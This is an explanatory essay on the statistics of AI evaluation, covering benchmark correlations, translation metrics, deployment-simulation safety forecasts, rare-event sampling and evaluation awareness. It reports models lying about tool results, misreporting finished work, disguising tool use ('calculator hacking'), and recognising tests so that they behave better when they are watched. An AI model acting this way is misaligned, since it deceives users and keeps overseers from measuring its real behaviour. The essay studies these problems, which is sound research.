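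Comparing only similar models doesn't make the benchmark worse, and as with the pilots, it doesn't change the slope relating ratings to benchmark scores. But other influences on ratings, such as a model's tone, account for 79% of the variance in ratings among the similar models, compared with 19% across all models.

Noise also matters more when the true differences are small. If two models would correctly answer 80% and 82% of all questions of a certain kind, the weaker one will come out ahead on a benchmark of 500 such questions about one time in five, assuming the models' mistakes are unrelated. If the weaker model's true rate were 60%, this would almost never happen. A longer benchmark reduces the noise, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between what the benchmark measures and what users value.

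Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes confidence intervals for it. Between September 2024 and February 2025, four models in turn held the record among models that do not reason at length before answering. Their scores ranged from 132.7 to 135.8, a difference of 3.1 points, but even the narrowest of their confidence intervals was 4.9 points wide. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0, and the lower end of its interval was 151.5. The index easily separates models released a year apart, but the order of the four earlier record-holders is uncertain.

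### Machine translation: the best systems and the outliers

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before today's language models existed. At an annual conference, people rate the output of competing translation systems, and researchers check how well automatic scores match the ratings. The best-known automatic score, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that a system's translation shares with a human translator's. In 2019, the conference's report showed that for 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the researchers dropped the weaker systems. Among only the best four systems, it was close to zero or negative, so automatic scores seemed unable to measure the quality of good translations.

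Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested this explanation by calculating the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings within groups of four or eight systems of neighbouring rank, starting with the worst and moving up one system at a time. The correlation rose and fell irregularly, rather than falling steadily as it should have if automatic scores failed only on good systems. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups have three systems in common. With four systems of similar quality, the correlation is mostly noise. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether automatic scores become less reliable as translations improve.

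They also recalculated the correlations after removing outliers, the systems that people had rated far above or below the rest.

| | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German, YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh, BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian to English, BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

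YiSi-1 compares the meaning of a translation with that of a human translation, and YiSi-2 compares it with that of the original sentence. For English to German, only 2 of the 22 systems were outliers, but removing them made YiSi-2's correlation disappear.

Range restriction can explain the first two rows. If removing the outliers cut the standard deviation of the human ratings to about 35% of its former value, the formula lowers BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81 and YiSi-1's from 0.99 to 0.92, as in the table. But it lowers YiSi-2's from 0.92 to only 0.63, and the actual figure is about zero. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between a metric's scores and human ratings, but YiSi-2 gave one very bad system a suitably low score, and its scores for the others were unrelated to human ratings.

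In the Gujarati row, removing the outlier raised the correlation because most automatic scores had rated that poor system too highly. Leaving it out hides this failure, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. The correlation across all systems shows whether a score can pick out a bad system, while the correlation without outliers is more relevant to someone choosing between good ones.

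Researchers mostly used BLEU for the second purpose. Papers typically claimed progress based on a gain of one or two BLEU points, but when the gap was that small, people judged the higher-scoring system to be better only about half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, human raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality.

### Two alignment measures that almost agree

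A wide spread of models can also make two measures look more alike than they are. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared two ways of ranking models by how often they behave badly. They took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and collected answers from 15 models made by four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour.

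The other measure was Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial conversations to provoke deception, resistance to human oversight and other serious misbehaviour. Eleven of the 15 models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names from release dates. The rank correlation, which uses models' positions instead of their scores, was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order on both lists. If there were no ties, these figures imply that one model's rank differed by two places, two other models' ranks differed by one place, and the remaining eight matched.

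The agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday conversations, some of them a single greeting. But differences in general quality could produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each measure is the sum of a model's general quality and something specific to that measure, and that the two specific parts are unrelated. If general quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and each specific part has one of 2 points, the correlation between the measures is

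10² ÷ (10² + 2²) ≈ 0.96

Among models whose general quality varies by only 2 points, the correlation between the two measures is 2² ÷ (2² + 2²) = 0.5, and among models of equal quality it is zero. Two measures that share only general quality can therefore agree almost as well as WildChat and Petri did. Those two also showed a similar trend over time, so a model's release date may predict its position on both lists.

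Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is correct. WildChat may pick up a broad tendency to behave safely that also applies when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

The correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations, because under both, one broad trait determines most of the ranking. A better test would compare models with similar rates of ordinary mistakes and check whether those that do better on WildChat also deceive less in Petri's conversations. Few models would qualify, so each would need many conversations to reduce the noise in its scores.

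The judge may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 could have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against a large bias, since one strong enough to move OpenAI's models up the WildChat list would probably have made the two lists differ more.

Agreement was weaker in a comparison limited to five OpenAI models. For each of 18 kinds of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often it occurred with WildChat prompts and in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is well above chance. Range restriction may explain part of the drop from 0.973, but the lower figure also compares WildChat with real use rather than with Petri, and it concerns single kinds of failure, some of them very rare, rather than an overall score. It is still more relevant to a company asking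 whether its new model is safer than its last one.

### Tests that every strong model passes

The difficulty of a benchmark can narrow the range of scores even when the models differ widely. The usual statistical model for this, which Epoch AI has used in its own work, gives every question a difficulty and every AI model an ability. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

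If every question on a benchmark has a difficulty of 0, models with abilities of 0 and 1 will score 50% and 73%. Models with abilities of 4 and 5 are just as far apart, but they will score 98.2% and 99.3%. A researcher would need about 23 times as many questions to detect the second difference as reliably as the first.

Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, came out in 2020, when the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but scores rose less than four points over the next two years, to 88.7% for GPT-4o and then 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

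Epoch AI corrected scores on a different benchmark for guessing and for the ceiling by subtracting the score that guessing would earn, then dividing by the difference between the maximum score and the guessing score. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, the same correction would turn GPT-4's 86.4% into 90% and GPT-4.1's 90.2% into 96%. The gap between the models grows from 3.8 points to 5.6, but the noise grows in the same proportion, so the correction does not make it easier to tell which model is better.

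METR's tasks for AI agents have a different kind of ceiling. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate requires tasks long enough that the model often fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With 31 tasks, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so METR could easily miss a real difference between two models near that level.

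Some recorded successes on the long tasks are also false. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. As of October 2026, METR's data file listed Claude Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without one. By 22 November, METR had not announced a new collection of tasks in *Notes*, its list of informal research updates.

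### Adding Anthropic's unreleased models

The choice of models also affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving. An index that combines many benchmarks can track progress for longer than a single benchmark, because harder benchmarks still separate models that have reached the ceiling on easier ones. Researchers who use such an index still have to choose which models to include in the trend.

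From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

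The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

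Looking only at released models can understate how much progress has sped up. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 20 points a year after that, and that it releases each model six months after finishing it. The models it released between October 2025 and October 2026 then reflect six months of slow progress, worth 5 points, and six months of fast progress, worth 10, for a total of 15. Progress therefore seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.

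The bias grows if the company holds back its strongest models because they are expensive to run or dangerous. Selecting on the outcome flattens the slope, as it did with the typing school that kept only people within a narrow band of speeds. Including internal models could instead exaggerate the trend if the company had fully tested only those that turned out well.

The unreleased models may also change the shape of the trend. According to the blog thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same rate. In the blog's view, the internal models rule this out.

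The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval, and other decisions changed the result more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because the index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

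The estimate depends on the comparison period because it is a ratio of two growth rates. If a company's models now gain 19 points a year and used to gain 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if they used to gain 13, it is about 1.5 times as fast. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period.

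The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may make progress look faster than it is. In March 2026, METR reported that people in charge of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. As with BLEU, a higher automatic score need not mean that people would prefer the result. But METR's estimate of progress could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated growth in models' practical effects.

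METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls the figure highly uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

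Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster and would expose commercially sensitive information. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and says that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

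## Chatbot safety tests: difficult prompts and ordinary use

Before releasing a new chatbot model, AI companies usually test it on prompts likely to cause trouble. These tests can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will do so with ordinary users, whose requests are mostly harmless. In 2026, OpenAI researchers tried to forecast such rates by giving a new model real conversations between users and the previous model. Their forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

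### Prompts chosen because earlier models failed

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it deliberately made the test difficult because its older tests had become too easy to show progress.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often GPT-5.4 failed this test and how often it failed in the same ways with ChatGPT users.

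| | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.011% |

OpenAI chose the test prompts for their difficulty, so the two columns should differ, but no single factor converts one into the other. The failure rate on the test was about 60 times the ordinary rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times the ordinary rate for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as helping with fraud, the test found no failures.

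A test built from an old model's failures can also show improvement when the new model is worse in ordinary use. Suppose the old model fails in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and the company turns those 100 into a test. The new model fails in 150 of the same 100,000 conversations, but only 30 of those are in the test. The failure rate falls from 100% to 30% on the test, while in ordinary use it rises by half. The test misses most of the new model's failures because its prompts were chosen from the old model's. OpenAI's test has the same kind of bias, but is less extreme because the models it compares pass most of the prompts.

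A narrow set of prompts can raise false alarms too. On the prompts about hate, the share of acceptable answers dropped from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues call their alternative deployment simulation. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, for example, they used conversations between ChatGPT users and GPT-5.2:

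1. They picked user messages at random from the old conversations and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. They removed the old model's reply and everything after it, and had the new model write a reply instead.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that failed was the forecast.
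5. After the release, they graded the new model's real replies in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would have responded to that reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The method also assumes that people will use the new model for much the same conversations as the old one.

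The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, which accounted for about 700,000 of the conversations, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, and the other nine included inventing facts, lying about a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

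Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the results; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts was also less straightforward than the study's title suggests. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set, which the main results use, on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

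### Predicting large changes

The simulation's clearest success was in predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three later releases, the rate of a type of harmful content covered by both methods rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation was right 84% of the time when the comparison also included kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts don't cover.

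Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is reasonable, because a test that every model passes can't predict an increase. But outside extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

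The size of the forecasts is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

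Much of that correlation comes from the wide range of rates, as it did with the benchmarks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any sensible forecast will reflect this. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87, with a median error that is also a factor of about 1.5.

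### No overall gain over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that nothing would change. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted. The simulation's forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis. The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 replies.

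| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, while a forecast of no change would have missed the increase entirely. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out this advantage. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been almost equally accurate.

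The simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. OpenAI argues in its summary that large changes matter most, which is true, but a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change. Selecting these categories afterwards also puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage. For example, a worthless forecast could double or halve every old rate on the toss of a coin. It would be closer than the assumption of no change half the time among categories whose rates doubled or halved, but always further off among those whose rates stayed the same. Eight out of 11 is better than half, but tossing a coin for each category would do at least that well about one time in nine.

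The simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates than forecasts based on the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 types of harmful content. The researchers had used the three previous models to convert scores on the difficult prompts into expected rates. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, but they do not treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before the release, that probability was 13%.

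### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to find it in advance. This one success involved a fairly common problem, so it doesn't show how many rarer problems the audit would miss.

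The method then failed on the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast that the rate would fall by about 85%, from 11 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about three times the GPT-5.2 rate and 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran the simulation again after the release, this time using GPT-5.4's own conversations. If the simulation were perfect, it would then reproduce the actual rate. Any remaining gap must come from the simulation, while the difference between the two simulated rates comes from using the wrong conversations:

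forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ simulated rate with the new conversations) × (simulated rate with the new conversations ÷ actual rate)

Suppose the actual rate is 40 per 100,000, the simulation gives 20 with the new model's conversations, and the original forecast, which used old conversations, was 25. The simulation halves the rate, and using the old conversations raises the simulated rate by a quarter. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 62.5% of the actual rate.

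In the real data, imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Unrepresentative conversations can therefore explain only a small part of the 21-fold error, and the simulation must have made calculator hacking at least eight times too rare. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they did not generate replies with the same software that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. A behaviour that involves a browser tool is likely to be sensitive to such differences.

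Using only the latest conversations may also reduce the smaller error that comes from old ones, since rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. However, OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during these periods, which could have caused some of that variation.

### Conversations the study left out

The 1.3 million conversations are a restricted sample of what people do with OpenAI's models. The study covered only the "Thinking" versions of the models and only users who let OpenAI use their data for improvements. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and software other companies built on the models through the API.

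Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal errors caused by these exclusions, because the researchers applied the same filters to the new conversations. Suppose the included conversations make up 60% of all use and have 10 failures per 100,000 replies, while the excluded 40% have 60. A forecast of 10 would look perfect, but the overall rate would be 30. Reweighting the included conversations could not correct this if none of them resembled the excluded ones. Williams and colleagues accordingly say that their estimates best represent the filtered conversations.

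The grading has a similar weakness. If GPT-5 Thinking misses half of all lies both before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the grading also depends on the model's intentions being visible in its written reasoning, which may not be the case for future models.

If OpenAI came to rely on the forecasts, it would create another gap in the evidence. The company says it has already used the method to inform decisions about releases. If an unfavorable forecast leads it to hold back a model, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right, just as nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

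Coding agents are especially hard to simulate because they read files, run programs and contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the researchers used another model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Employees' coding sessions may still differ from customers', and the sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code.

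### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

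This is a good result for conversations that were two or three years old. WildChat's users had also agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. But the averages hide some large errors. In Sheahan and Carroll's related analysis of five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An underestimate that large could make a serious problem look negligible.

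The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour associated with agents: lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, promising to work in the background and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report across all the misalignment categories, most of which are on this list. They probably calculated the two averages differently, and a few extreme values may account for much of the larger figure. The ratio is therefore more reliable as evidence that the agentic forecasts were worse than as a measure of how much worse they were.

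The likely reason is a lack of overlap. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and few resembled a long task with tools. In short conversations without tools, a model has little opportunity to misreport a tool's output or exaggerate its progress. WildChat did, however, elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. But the comparison was with ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat would probably be a worse guide to coding agents.

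Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the greatest loss of accuracy for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts. The error there roughly tripled.

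### Why testers still need unusual prompts

A representative sample contains few rare events. If a harm occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of including a case. A tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Such harms still matter because so many people use these models. At a billion messages a day, a failure that happens once in ten million messages would occur about 100 times daily. A single case could be serious, such as one involving help with a weapon. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as an addition to adversarial testing, and its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra still includes results on challenging requests from real use and from people trying to break the model.

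Testers can sometimes study rare cases and still estimate a realistic rate by oversampling dangerous conversations and then reweighting the results. Suppose that 10,000 out of ten million conversations concern weapons. The model gives a harmful reply in one in 1,000 of these and never in the others, so the overall rate is one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 on weapons and would probably contain no harmful replies.

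The tester instead takes all 10,000 conversations about weapons and 90,000 of the others, and finds about ten harmful replies. Without any adjustment, the failure rate would be one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. But conversations about weapons make up 10% of this sample and only 0.1% of ordinary use, so each conversation about weapons should count as one hundredth of a conversation. With this weighting, the estimate is one in a million.

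The method works well only if the tester knows which conversations are likely to produce harmful replies. Each of the 90,000 other conversations represents 111 conversations in ordinary use, so if one of them produced a harmful reply, the estimated rate would rise from 10 to 121 per ten million. OpenAI has since announced LASER, a method for finding the conversations most worth evaluating. To estimate the overall failure rate from the failures it finds, the tester must also know each conversation's chance of selection.

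### Sampling more dangerous replies

The same request can get different replies because language models generate text partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. When each model answered each request once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Testing each prompt only once can therefore make two models look equally safe when they are not.

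To avoid generating so many replies, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, and sampled from this less safe version. They then corrected for the alteration by giving each reply a weight:

weight = chance that the original model writes the reply ÷ chance that the altered model writes it

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so half the time. If the alteration makes every harmful reply 5,000 times as likely, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 attempts, the altered model gives about 250 harmful replies, and their weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original model's rate.

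In practice the weights differ from reply to reply, and a few large ones can make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for an altered model that stayed close to the original. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates, and they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also requires overlap, meaning that the altered model must be able to write every harmful reply that the original could write.

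Other methods make the search more efficient. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model but directs more of the sampling to half-written replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event. According to the paper, ordinary sampling may need about a million replies to measure an event that happens once in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure how often the blends misbehave, and extend the trend to the safe model. Like the correction for the pilots' test scores, this method assumes that a relationship holds in a range where nobody has observed it.

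These methods estimate the risk for a given request, but users phrase requests in many ways. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A company still needs to know what people will ask, and a new feature may lead them to ask for things that don't appear in earlier conversations.

### When the raters are unrepresentative

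Many evaluations ask people to judge whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or harmful. These raters may differ from the chatbot's users, and some stop when the material becomes unpleasant. A test could therefore give the wrong answer even if its conversations are perfectly representative.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine two ways of correcting for this. One is to train a statistical model on the available ratings and predict how the target population would rate the replies. The other is to reweight the raters. Their formula starts with the prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors:

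estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (actual rating − predicted rating) among the raters

Suppose 10% of young people and 30% of old people would call a certain reply harmful. The target population is half young and half old, so 20% of it would call the reply harmful. But 80% of the raters are young, so the unweighted average across all raters is 14%.

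If the prediction is a crude 15% for everyone, correct weights will still give the right estimate. The actual rating is 5 points below the prediction for the young and 15 points above it for the old. Weighted equally, these errors average +5 points, which raises the estimate from 15% to 20%. If the weights are wrong but the predictions are correct for each group, the predicted average is already 20% and there are no errors to correct. The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be right. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 15% for everyone and no reweighting, the estimate is 14%, the same as the plain average.

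To improve the predictions, the researchers also asked a language model to rate each reply as a person of a particular age, sex or background would. The model's ratings were poor substitutes for people's ratings when used alone, but they helped predict how people would rate the replies.

The researchers took two collections of conversations, deliberately distorted the mix of raters and conversations, and removed some ratings. They then tested the method by counting how often a 95% confidence interval contained the right answer.

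| | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 7% |
| Best earlier method | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust method | 93% | 86% |

On PRISM, estimates from reweighting alone were wrong by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 points for the plain average. Reweighting did badly because weights are hard to estimate for something as varied as text. The doubly robust method in the table avoids part of this problem by estimating each weight directly instead of dividing one uncertain estimate by another.

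The test was partly artificial, because GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings for PRISM, and although people produced those for DICES, the researchers simulated which ones were missing. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same reply the same way, whichever population they came from. But paid raters who have read hundreds of offensive replies may be harder to shock than users of the same age and background, and neither the predictions nor the weights would correct for that.

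## Evaluation awareness: evidence only from recognizable tests

AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that also covers a model's tendency to reason that someone is testing it. If a model recognizes every test and behaves better whenever it does, its developers will see only its better behaviour.

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. The table shows invented rates of unsafe replies.

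| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognizes a test | 20% | 2% |
| Model does not | 20% | 15% |

If the model recognizes all of the company's tests, the company will find that training cut unsafe replies by 18 percentage points. That estimate is correct for the tests, so the study is internally valid. But in ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the reduction is only about 5 points. Recognition is an effect modifier, and the sample includes only cases where the model recognizes the test. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, and reweighting can't correct it because the sample has no overlap with the cases where the model doesn't suspect a test.

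### How easily models recognize tests

As part of their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary use. They collected transcripts of the model in traditional tests and in real ChatGPT conversations, then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 label each transcript as a test or as ordinary use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.

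The tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios with an incentive to deceive. Some had never been published, so familiarity with public benchmarks can't explain the result. The copies mostly relied on obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution". Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

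Smaller models are worse at this. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 500 transcripts to 37 openly available models, and 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.5 for random guessing.

Even this overstates how well the models could tell tests from real requests. In a second collection of prompts, some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC there was 0.622. One model's score fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, which is close to guessing, because it had mainly learned what benchmarks look like.

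### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so, and acting on it, which a single "awareness rate" can combine. The figure of nearly 100% for GPT-5.2 concerns only recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an interaction is a test does not show whether it noticed while answering.

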